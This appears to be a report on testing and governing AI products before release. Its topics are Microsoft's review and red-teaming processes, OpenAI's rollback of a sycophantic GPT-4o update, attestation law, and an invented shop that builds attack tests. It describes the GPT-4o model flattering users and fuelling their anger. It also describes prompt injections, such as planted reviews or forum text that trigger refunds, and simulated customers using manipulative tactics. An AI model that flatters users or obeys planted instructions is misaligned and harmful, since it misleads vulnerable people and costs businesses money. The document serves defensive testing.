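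Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner and Howard described in 2005, now covers AI. In a February blog post, Microsoft (2026) listed six new areas of work: modelling threats to AI systems, observing their behaviour, protecting their memory, controlling agents' identities and permissions, managing how teams publish models, and shutting systems down safely. The company acknowledged that model updates, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour outpace traditional reviews and leave less time for testing.

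Microsoft sets the conditions for a release in its Responsible AI Standard, not in the post. It rewrote the standard over the past year. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and a tool uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. This is quick and requires no expertise in risk. But it depends on accurate answers from people who want to release something, so Microsoft has added quality controls.

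Some products get a further "Sensitive Use" review. It applies when a foreseeable use could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. There were more than 450 such cases in the same year, and over 30% involved agents or similar products. Microsoft also gave this review to Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, because it could act on a user's behalf. The shop assistant might qualify for the same reason, although a refund tool doesn't obviously meet any of the three criteria.

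At Microsoft, who red-teams a product depends on the product's risk. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that when the company does not consider a product high-risk, the team that built it generally does the manual red-teaming, and reviewers look at the results as part of a launch readiness assessment. The company's central AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, red-teams high-risk products. Microsoft (2023) promised this independence for high-risk systems and said it had adopted the arrangement from the financial services industry.

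Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The 2,500 reviews cover a period that only partly overlaps with that year, and an operation may cover more than one release. Even so, the central team can only have attacked a small share of what Microsoft reviewed. For most releases, the quality of the red-teaming probably depended on the product team.

Reviews also recur. Microsoft typically conducts security reviews during the initial design, before release phases or major updates, and at least once a year.

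The main record is an impact assessment, in which the team documents how it has met each requirement, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*. An internal workflow tool holds the documents, and since September 2024 a dashboard has shown which requirements teams have completed, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The AI Red Team keeps its results separately, and staff must request access for each operation. Restricting access to a collection of working attacks makes sense, but it may also make it harder for product teams to learn from each other's failures.

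Several groups take part in the release decision. The product team first reviews its risk management with experts from elsewhere in the company, who can add requirements as well as recommendations. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central process for evaluating and approving releases, with red-team results as one of the inputs. For Microsoft's small Phi models, the developers and the experts decided together when the models were safe enough, partly by comparing them with similar models already on the market. That comparison is useful, but a model can do well simply because its competitors are weak.

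The Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy, and a council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer sit above the reviewers. Microsoft explains who advises a product team more clearly than who prevails if the team and its reviewers disagree. Its account of last year's reviews gives the number of cases but not how many the reviewers rejected or delayed. A reviewer who can add requirements has real influence, but outsiders can't tell from these figures how often reviewers have stopped anything.

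Google DeepMind assigns the decision more clearly, to the internal governance body that approves its safety cases.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Microsoft also builds products on models that it did not train. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, has used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, which AGORA dates to October 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review by the board before a model was first released or used in another product.

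The firm behind the shop assistant could not expect a seat on such a board. It could copy another of Microsoft's practices and retest models that their producers have already tested. In 2024, the AI Red Team attacked every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service.

The rewritten Responsible AI Standard also has rules for complete AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies, for its own employees or for visitors to its websites. These put Microsoft in the position of the shop, which buys the assistant from the software firm. Under the rules, as Microsoft describes them, a team:

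- reads the developer's documentation and checks whether the planned use is restricted, in which case it must stop, or sensitive, in which case it needs a review
- considers how people might misuse the application and reduces the risks it finds
- records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead
- makes sure that trained staff can override or halt the application
- writes a plan for incidents and, where feasible, coordinates with the developer on fixing them.

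A shop could do most of this without any red-teamers, and it would at least have a record of who accepted which risk. But the process relies heavily on the developer's documentation. If the developer wrote that it had "tested extensively for prompt injection", the shop would have to ask how many attempts the developer had made and on which version.

### Central teams, product teams and outsiders

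Microsoft uses all three kinds of tester, and each has a weakness that another can partly make up for.

| Testers | Independence | Speed | Knowledge of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central red team | Separate from the product team, but employed by the same company | Must choose among many products | Knows attacks well, but has to learn each product |
| Product team | Tests its own work | Can test every change | Knows the tools, data and intended behaviour best |
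| Outside testers | Do not work for the company, though it may choose and pay them | Need contracts and secure access | Depends on the access they get |
| Bug bounty participants | Choose their own targets within the programme's rules | Usually start after release | Usually see only what a customer sees |

The developers of the shop assistant know that the refund tool trusts a certain field in the order database, which an outsider might take days to discover. But they also assume that nobody can write to that field, so they may never test it. A central team would be more likely to question that assumption, and it can reuse what it learns. For example, Microsoft's testers used less common languages and scripts to get around safeguards in the Phi-3.5 models, and this became a standard part of their tests of other models.

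Outsiders can supply expertise that a company lacks. Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red-teaming last year, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. Its security response centre also received more than 11,000 unsolicited submissions in 2025, of which just over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability". A company that starts a bug bounty therefore needs staff to review reports that turn out not to reveal a problem.

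Some of the reports are worth that effort. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log customers rely on to see who opened them. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. The company fixed the flaw, but customers had already been using a product with an incomplete log.

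Microsoft handles flaws differently depending on who reports them. When an outsider reports one that is serious enough, Microsoft assigns it to the product team, and the security response centre verifies the repair, with the reporter's help if feasible. Microsoft says that flaws its own staff report go directly to the product team, which assesses and fixes them. This is faster, but it gives the team facing the deadline more control over how serious a flaw looks. A firm can keep most of the speed by having whoever found the flaw test the repair.

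A small firm can't maintain a separate red team, but it could ask a developer from another product to attack the shop assistant for two days before each major release and hire an outsider once a year. The developer would still work for the same managers, but she wouldn't be judging her own code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's account, which lennxa reproduces in part in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this could be a safety problem for people who were struggling with their mental health or relying on the model emotionally.

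OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release. Its offline evaluations, which are tests run before users are involved, generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get the new version with those of users who have the old one, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers had also used the model, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

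OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look specifically for it. Some testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. The company was researching related problems, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It went ahead with the release despite the testers' concerns because ordinary users had responded well, as the journalist Carl Franzen reported.

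The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's later conclusion that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People tend to enjoy agreement, at least for a while, so a model that had learned to please them would be expected to do well in a short test of whether they were pleased. The A/B test measured much the same thing as those ratings, so its result added less independent evidence than it seemed to.

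Users quickly noticed the flattery. Late on Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes this as a temporary fix while the company replaced the model. By April 29, OpenAI had announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was rolling back the update. It also planned to revise its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add guardrails for honesty.

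OpenAI then changed its release rules. According to Franzen, it promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, and problems with reliability or personality as formal grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to expert testers' feedback. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) describes the change as testing a model's behaviour and personality like any other safety risk.

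Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. That criticism is fair, but a rule that any tester's unease blocks a release would be impractical, because testers will often dislike something about a new model. Testers said this one felt slightly off, but nobody could tell from that what to fix. OpenAI's process lacked a step between ignoring the remark and cancelling the launch, such as delaying the update for a few days to work out what was bothering the testers and measure it.

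A simple test for sycophancy would have been to give the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a rival's, and compare the verdicts. A large difference would suggest that the model was responding to the person more than to the plan. OpenAI could have set a limit on that difference, above which the update would fail.

Making personality a blocking concern is an improvement because somebody now has to consider it, but it doesn't establish how much flattery is too much. The next unexpected fault may also fall outside the four categories. The firm behind the shop assistant should assume that its own list of criteria is incomplete, as it learned from its order lookup app. If a tester reports that the assistant "gives in too easily", the firm can require someone to write a test for this or sign a record explaining why the release should go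 ahead without one.

### Changes that call for a new test

OpenAI's emergency repair was a change to the system prompt, which shows how much a few sentences of instructions can matter. Microsoft reports a similar effect in its Phi-4 multimodal model, which can process speech. The model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. Adding an instruction not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. If someone later deleted that instruction while shortening the prompt, the behaviour would presumably return, even though the model hadn't changed.

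NIST's AI profile lists two reasons to test again, retraining and new data sources, but a firm that builds on a model needs a longer list.

| Change | What could go wrong in the shop assistant | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The model learns a harmful pattern or forgets how to refuse | All attacker goals, with new attacks as well as stored ones |
| New model version from the provider | Old attacks fail, but different ones work | The same, plus the grader's accuracy |
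| Edited system prompt | A deleted sentence was blocking an attack | All stored attacks and ordinary customer requests |
| New tool | A planted review can now change a delivery address | New attacker goals for that tool, with new attacks |
| New data source | Strangers can put text where only staff could before | Prompt injections planted in that source |
| Changed filter or permission | The refund tool accepts a request it used to refuse | Direct tests of the filter or tool, then attacks on the whole assistant |

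These changes often come from different departments. A developer adds a tool, but a marketing manager might rewrite the instructions to make the assistant sound friendlier, and the provider might update the model without consulting anyone at the firm. A rule that covers only source code would miss the new instructions and the model update. In 2024, more Microsoft product teams came to the company's reviewers because they were moving to a newer model, which suggests that those teams did not regard an upgrade as routine.

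A provider can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If the provider offers fixed versions, the firm should specify one in its settings and move to the next only after testing it. It should also run a small set of stored attacks every day, even when the firm has changed nothing. A sudden difference in the results would be a reason to ask the provider what happened.

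Running every test after every change would be too expensive. Correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's greeting, for example, does not justify two days of work by a skilled attacker. Stored tests can run automatically after every change, while people attack the assistant again when it gets a different model, a new kind of action or a new source of untrusted text. Small changes can still add up, so the firm also needs a maximum interval between full tests. Microsoft's minimum of one security review a year seems low for an agent whose model may change several times in that period.

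### Staged release and rollback

The draft of SSDF 1.2 recommends releasing updates in stages under PS.4, and companies already do this with AI products. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to participants in its early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Copilot Health, which answers questions about people's health records, started in May with selected adults in the United States, the group its developers had done their research with.

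How much a stage can reveal depends on the number of people in it. Suppose a new version of the shop assistant goes badly wrong in one conversation in 10,000. If the first group has 2,000 conversations in a week, the chance of even one such failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 = 18%

With 100,000 conversations a day after full release, the firm could expect about ten failures daily. The small group limits the damage, but a week with no observed failures is weak evidence that the version is safe. The firm is more likely to find failures if testers attack the assistant during that week.

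The firm also has to decide beforehand what would stop the rollout. OpenAI's A/B test exposed only a few people to the sycophantic model, but their approval counted as a reason to continue. Microsoft's Ask Microsoft web agent answers customers' questions about products and prices. Microsoft releases changes to the agent in stages and can pause or reverse them. It also runs automated tests of safety and of whether the answers match their sources. These tests can detect a false answer that the customer was happy with, and Microsoft halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard.

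Rolling back an AI product can be more complicated than restoring an old program, because its behaviour depends on the model, instructions, filters and tools together. If the firm restores last month's instructions but keeps this month's model, it has a combination that nobody has tested. It should store each released combination as a unit and practise switching back to it. It also has to check that the provider still offers the old model.

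Some effects remain after a rollback. The firm cannot easily recover a refund it has already paid. If the assistant stores memories between conversations, a false memory that an attacker planted earlier will still be there after the firm restores the old model. The firm needs a way to find and delete such memories, or at least to switch the memory feature off.

### From a failure to a regression test

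Once the firm has contained a failure, testers treat the attack that caused it like one that succeeded before release. They repeat it, check the repair against variations of it and add it to the regression suite so that later versions face it too. Because they did not set up this attack themselves, they first need a record of what happened. If a planted review produced a refund, for example, the firm saves the conversation, the review, the tool calls and the exact version of every component, and removes customers' personal details. A tester then shortens the review until she knows which part caused the refund, which makes it easier to write useful variations.

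Microsoft's free tool RAMPART turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can repeat, IT Brief Australia reports. A finding in one product may also apply to others, so when Microsoft confirms a problem in an AI service, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models. The software firm could do the same if it sold a second assistant to hotels, since a review that fools one may well fool the other.

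### What gets in the way

Lack of time is the most visible obstacle. Microsoft reviewed more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, an increase of about 90%. The AI Red Team's operations rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but reviews seem to be growing faster than the central team's capacity to attack products. Microsoft has responded by sorting cases automatically and training staff in each division to prepare teams for review. This is sensible, but it makes the initial questions more important, because a risky product whose answers look harmless may never reach an expert.

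Reusing an existing process saves some of that time because developers already know where to file a request and whom to ask. When Microsoft's internal security group started reviewing generative AI, it wanted to use as many of the company's existing software development and release systems as it could, according to *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure*. But an old form won't have a field for the system prompt or the number of attack attempts unless someone adds one.

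Reviewers also have to get along with the people they review. In its post on the extended lifecycle, Microsoft says it wants security guidance to feel like partnership rather than policing. Developers are more likely to bring problems to a colleague who helps them, and early advice disrupts a project less than a late refusal. But someone who has spent months helping a team may find it hard to block its release. A company can reduce this risk by having one person advise the team and another decide on the release, much as Microsoft once separated the "security buddy" from the Final Security Review.

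Unclear ownership also causes delays. When a planted review leads to a refund, the developers of the refund tool can blame the model, the people who write the instructions can blame the tool, and both can blame the provider. Each may be partly right. The release record should therefore name one person responsible for getting the fault fixed, even if someone else repairs it.

A severity scale helps a firm decide which faults to fix first, so that repairs don't go to whichever tester argues best. Microsoft publishes one for AI, called a bug bar, with categories and severity levels for common security and content problems. Moderate findings may still go unfixed because they never become urgent, so the firm can give each one a repair deadline. If nobody has fixed the fault by then, the firm holds the next release until a manager who does not run the product signs a new exception.

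## What outsiders can demand: attestation, audits and law

The shops that use the assistant cannot see the firm's failed test runs or its log of exceptions unless the firm shares them. The SSDF does not require the firm to do so, because it is voluntary guidance. From 2022 until early 2026, the US government made parts of the SSDF a condition for selling software to federal agencies. That condition no longer applies, but agencies and private buyers can still write the practices into their contracts.

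### How voluntary guidance became a condition of sale

In 2020, intruders got into the networks of several federal agencies through malicious code hidden in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. In May 2021, President Biden used Executive Order 14028 to direct NIST to identify practices that make the software supply chain more secure. He also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, to make agencies comply with them. The SSDF became one of the two documents containing those practices.

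*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), the OMB memorandum known as M-22-18, allowed agencies to use software from outside producers only if each producer attested that it followed practices from NIST's guidance. The rule covered software developed after September 14, 2022, and older software once it had a major new version. Agencies could also ask for more, such as a software bill of materials, results from automated tools or, for critical products, an assessment by an outside organisation.

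The rule legally bound agencies, not their suppliers. *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that Biden's order left a separate council on procurement rules to write a contract clause for suppliers. In January 2025, Biden was still ordering officials to recommend wording for such a clause. In the meantime, suppliers complied because agencies were not supposed to use their software otherwise.

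Young (2023), in *Update to Memorandum M-22-18*, postponed the deadlines and narrowed the rule. Agencies no longer needed attestations for free software such as web browsers, since users cannot negotiate with its producer. They also did not need them from the makers of components inside a product, because Young considered the producer of the finished product best placed to ensure its security.

That is reasonable for a PDF library, which the producer can scan, replace or repair, but less so for a language model that runs on another company's servers. If the firm sold its assistant to an agency, it would have to answer for a model whose weights it had never seen.

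### What the signature covered

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies from attack, released the standard form in March 2024. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) requires the signature of the producer's chief executive or of an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attests to four things:

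- The company develops and builds the software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and monitoring.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy.
- It records where its own code and outside components came from, as far as feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities continuously and before each release, has a policy for dealing with those it finds before release, and accepts reports from outsiders.

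An appendix links these statements to 31 of the 42 tasks in SSDF version 1.1. The 31 include setting release criteria and testing executable code, but not threat modelling or the task that suggests, among other things, making one leader accountable for releases.

The firm could have signed this form truthfully while its order lookup app was exposing strangers' addresses. It had an automated test suite, a policy on vulnerabilities and a way for customers to report them. Producers use the form to attest that they have such processes, so they can sign it truthfully even if their product is badly flawed. The form also has no pass mark, and a vulnerability policy may allow a manager to accept a vulnerability without fixing it.

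A signature still gave the agency a named person to hold responsible, and a wilfully false statement to the government can be a crime. But the signer attested only "to the best of my knowledge", which makes a wilful falsehood harder to prove. A producer could instead attach an assessment by an approved outside organisation, and then nobody at the company had to sign.

Producers who could not attest could instead list the practices they did not follow, describe what they did to reduce the risk, and submit a plan for adopting those practices. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension. If the agency found it unsatisfactory or did not ask for an extension, it had to stop using the software. This resembles a gate with a recorded exception, but the buyer applies it.

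The attestation never specifically covered AI. CISA released the form four months before NIST published the AI profile, and the form does not mention models, prompt injection or red-teaming. Vulnerability checks would cover the ordinary code around a model, and a conscientious producer might have tested attacks on the model too. But a producer that had never tested its model with a planted review could still sign the form.

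An attestation also remained binding for later versions of the product until the producer reported that its practices had changed. The producer could therefore change models several times without signing a new attestation, as long as it followed the same practices.

### More checking, then less

Four days before leaving office, Biden tried to make attestations easier to verify with Executive Order 14144. The order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), notes that some suppliers had committed to good security practices and then failed to fix well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities.

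Under the order's plan, suppliers would send machine-readable attestations and supporting records to CISA. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and continuously test a sample against the records. Suppliers could respond to findings against them. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results with the suppliers' names, and the order encouraged him to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

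Checking even a small sample of attestations could have changed suppliers' incentives. If CISA had checked a random 5% each year and published the names of suppliers that failed, a supplier with a false attestation would have had about a 23% chance of being checked within five years.

President Trump removed this plan in June 2025, before it could produce any results. His Executive Order 14306 struck out the provisions on submitting and checking attestations (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). He kept a consortium with industry to demonstrate the SSDF in use, and the instruction to update the framework, which led to the draft of version 1.2. He also told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include AI vulnerabilities in their agencies' existing vulnerability management. This fits the view that AI models need the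 same security routines as other software.

The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as shifting federal cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or removing them. The basic requirement to obtain an attestation stayed in force for another seven months. On January 23, 2026, OMB's new director rescinded both of Young's memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05; Vought, 2026).

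Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop security assurance policies that suit their own risks. Vought allows them to keep using the attestation form and to write contracts that require a software bill of materials on request. He also refers them to the SSDF as a resource. Agencies no longer have to ask for what Young's rule required, though they can still ask for almost all of it.

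### Putting the AI profile in a contract

A private buyer has always been in that position. A contract can make any part of the SSDF or the AI profile binding on its parties.

A clause that only requires the supplier to "follow SP 800-218A" would achieve little, because the profile leaves the number of attacks and the pass mark to each firm's policy. The shop would do better to name particular items, such as following the PW.8.2 recommendations on testing and retesting, with 598 different planted reviews for each new model version, and reporting every run. If it wants the supplier to act on items that the profile marks as considerations, it should write those actions into the contract as duties, because the supplier can otherwise satisfy the items by considering them without acting.

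The contract also has to divide the work between model producer, system producer and acquirer, which the profile leaves to them. For the shop assistant, a sensible division might look like this:

| Subject | Model producer | Software firm | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Protects them and records where the data came from | Checks any model it downloads, and gets a written assurance for one it rents | Asks which model and version the assistant uses |
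| Red-teaming | Attacks the model and reports the number of attempts and successes | Attacks the whole assistant, including the refund tool | Reads the results and asks about gaps |
| Output validation | Documents the model's known weaknesses | Writes and tests the checks on refunds | Sets the refund period and daily cap |
| Changes | Gives notice before it alters a hosted model | Tests again and tells the shop what changed | Reports changes of its own, such as opening reviews to the public |
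| Incidents | Investigates faults in the model | Contains the harm and saves the evidence | Reports suspicious refunds promptly |

This takes two contracts, because the shop buys from the firm and only the firm deals with the model's producer. If the firm promises the shop 30 days' notice of a model change but gets no notice itself, it will break its promise the first time the producer updates the model. The firm should negotiate notice from the producer first, or promise the shop only what it can deliver.

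A buyer's bargaining power limits what it can demand. A large retailer could insist on these terms, but a shop with three employees will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Young exempted free software with the same problem in mind. Small buyers depend more on large customers to demand good terms that the supplier then offers to everyone, or on laws that apply whether or not the buyer asks.

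The US military may become such a customer. According to *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026), section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and accidental data exposure, and it applies to model weights as well as source code. The department must then add it to its procurement rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its scheme for assessing contractors.

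The act requires the framework to draw on established standards, including the NIST series the AI profile belongs to. Ferraro, a lawyer whose firm advises contractors, thinks the department buys enough to influence standards well beyond defence. Congress ordered binding AI security requirements for defence suppliers at about the time OMB was removing the general requirement for everyone else. Their effect on release testing will depend on the framework's details.

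### Laws that bear on testing before release

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty to test AI models by attacking them. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can voluntarily follow an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply.

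Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity once the high-risk duties apply. An ordinary AI shop assistant would not usually count as high-risk, and the firm running it would have no duties under Article 55 merely because it rented a model from a company that did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of most products with digital elements, whether or not they contain AI.

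In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop frontier models. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These thresholds cover a handful of companies and exclude nearly everyone who builds products on their models.

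These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Before or when they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that these summaries must be machine-readable, to help others verify claims about the model.

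The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Summaries disagree about when the rest of the law takes effect. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives January 1, 2027 for incident reporting, but Cooley gives 2028 for the whole law. A company that may qualify should prepare for the earlier date until it has checked the statute.

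An annual audit examines whether the developer followed its framework and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), also covers the company's internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must also give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, but can impose confidentiality rules. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the bill bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

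Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits. Illinois also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. An engineer who saw a manager skip a test could report it this way long before an audit.

The audit compares a developer's conduct with a framework that the developer wrote, so a company that promises little can comply easily. With GPT-6 Astra, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised and who approved the release, but would have had no published standard for judging the safeguards.

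Auditors also arrive too late to block most releases. Their reports include recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026), which may improve the next release, but a developer could ship several models between annual audits.

The accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also deals with internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so buyers and the public cannot enforce it.

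### The argument over mandates

Supporters of mandates argue that buyers may not be able to tell how thoroughly an AI product was tested. Suppose two firms both advertise that they have "extensively tested" their assistants. One spent $200,000 attacking its assistant and fixing the flaws it found, while the other tested for an afternoon. If a buyer can't tell them apart, it will probably choose the cheaper one, and the careful firm will lose money because of its testing. A requirement to disclose evidence, with a penalty for lying, would let that firm prove the difference.

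Their evidence is mostly about failures. SolarWinds showed that one supplier's weak security could expose many agencies, and Executive Order 14144 described suppliers that broke their commitments. But the broken commitments also support the critics, since they show that suppliers don't always follow the practices they promise to follow. That is a better reason to check attestations than to collect more of them.

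Vought makes the main case against the old rule, calling its processes "unproven and burdensome" and arguing that they favoured compliance over real investment in security. He adds that they kept agencies from developing their own requirements and neglected insecure hardware. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* agrees that a compliance checkbox is not security, but warns that the change could undo the little consistency that had begun to develop. Sonatype sells tools for managing software components, so it benefits when buyers ask about those components.

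It is fair to call the form "unproven", because agencies used it for less than two years and neither Young nor Vought provides data on whether suppliers who signed it had fewer vulnerabilities or breaches. Young did tell OMB to start counting the products that fell short and the extensions that agencies needed. Those counts could show how many suppliers missed the minimum, but not whether signing the form improved security.

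The argument that the form was burdensome is weaker. CISA estimated that completing it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including time to gather the information. Changing a company's practices to match would cost far more, but that money would be spent on security. Vought gives no figures for either cost.

His replacement could even create more paperwork. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes a shift from uniform requirements to a different approach at each agency, with practical effects that are not yet known. A supplier with ten federal customers might have to answer ten questionnaires instead of one form. Agencies could avoid that by agreeing on common questions or continuing to accept the old form.

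Machine-readable evidence would address part of the critics' complaint. If the firm's testing tools recorded the model version, each attacker goal, and the number of attempts and successes, a customer's software could check the results against the contract's limits after every release. Nobody would have to write a statement, and the firm would already have the data. But an accurate record could still describe only ten weak attacks, so an expert has to judge the test at least once.

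An independent audit provides that judgment. An auditor can read failed runs and ask why the team stopped a test early. She can also keep the attacks confidential, which a public report could not. But the company usually chooses and pays her, and even if her fee does not depend on this year's result, she may hope for next year's contract.

The two methods work best together, and buyers can match them to the risk. Young's original rule let agencies require an outside assessment for critical products and accept self-attestation for the rest. For the shop assistant, the firm could pay for one audit a year and give every customer the report along with its test records. A shop with three employees could not afford its own auditor, but it could ask to see the report before renewing its contract.

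## A worked example: adding AI gates to an existing release process

Ferndale Kitchenware is an invented online shop, and its figures are illustrative. It has 40 employees, 12 of them developers, and releases a new version of its website every two weeks. The shops in earlier examples bought a finished assistant, but Ferndale is building its own on a model it rents from a provider. It expects the assistant to handle about 1,000 customer conversations a day and to issue a refund in about 8% of them.

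### The process before the assistant

Each release takes ten working days. Developers merge about 40 changes in the first seven. A second developer reviews each change, and automated tools test it, scan the code and look for vulnerable libraries. On day 8 the release manager freezes a release candidate, the exact build that Ferndale intends to ship. Staff try it for two days, and it goes to every customer on day 10. Once a year an outside company does a penetration test on one of the 26 releases.

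Ferndale keeps all of this and adds six checks without lengthening the cycle. It packages the assistant's model version, instructions, tools and filters into a bundle that it can release separately from the rest of the website. If the assistant fails a test, the website still goes out on day 10 with the previous bundle. If the two had to be released together, one failed AI test would delay everybody's work, and managers would be under heavy pressure to make an exception.

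### The threat model

At the design review, a developer presents how someone could misuse the assistant, and a colleague who did not design it looks for gaps. The team had planned for the assistant to read product reviews as well as customers' messages. The colleague objects, citing a test in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026). A user asked an agent only to summarise a forum thread, but an attack planted through the thread got the agent to refund a non-refundable gift-card order. Ferndale's customers can read reviews for themselves, so the team decides that the assistant will not read them.

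That leaves dishonest customers as the main threat. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) models them as people who word their requests to get around the policy for their own benefit. The team lists three things these customers might want: a refund on someone else's order or sent to another account, another customer's personal details, and a refund they don't deserve.

Ordinary code can prevent most bad refunds. The refund tool takes the customer's identity from the login, pays only the original card, and normally waits until the warehouse has scanned the returned item. Customers don't have to send back items that arrived broken, so for these claims the code instead requires a photo, a price of $40 or less, and no similar claim by that customer in the past 90 days. It also limits such refunds to $500 a day in total.

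But the code cannot check whether the photo shows a broken item, so the model has to judge that. The AI profile suggests checking during risk modelling that a model does not make significant security decisions without a person involved. Ferndale decides that a $40 refund is not significant, and sends larger claims to staff.

### A short suite and a full test

The short suite runs at every merge and has 60 stored conversations: 30 attacks, 20 genuine refund requests and 10 questions about Ferndale's returns policy. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building such a suite from core workflows and past failures, and checking whether each answer breaks a rule instead of whether its wording has changed.

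A wrong recipient or a leaked address blocks the merge. The team allows up to two other failures per run. The first version of the assistant averages 0.9 of these failures per run, so a limit of zero would block nearly 60% of harmless merges. A limit of two blocks about 6%, or two or three merges per cycle.

The full test has 1,800 conversations and runs overnight on day 8. It costs $360, at 20 cents per conversation. Running it at every merge would cost $14,400 per cycle, compared with $480 for the short suite. On day 9 the security engineer reads every reported failure, then spends the rest of the morning attacking the assistant by hand.

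In the full test, a second language model plays the customers. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test agents in a simulated shop. Its simulated customer has a story and a set of tactics, such as urgency or claiming that another employee has already approved the request, and changes tactics when the agent refuses. Ferndale copies this, but also shows half of its simulated customers the returns policy, since real customers can read it on the website.

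Three other details of that study affect Ferndale's test:

- Some attacks followed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation. Failure rates were 17 percentage points higher on average than in the basic test, so Ferndale starts half of its attacks this way.
- The model playing the customer sometimes refused to act dishonestly. Ferndale replaces those conversations, because counting them as failed attacks would make the assistant look safer than it is.
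- Each attack had at least one matching legitimate request. Ferndale also tests genuine requests, since an assistant that refused everyone would otherwise pass.

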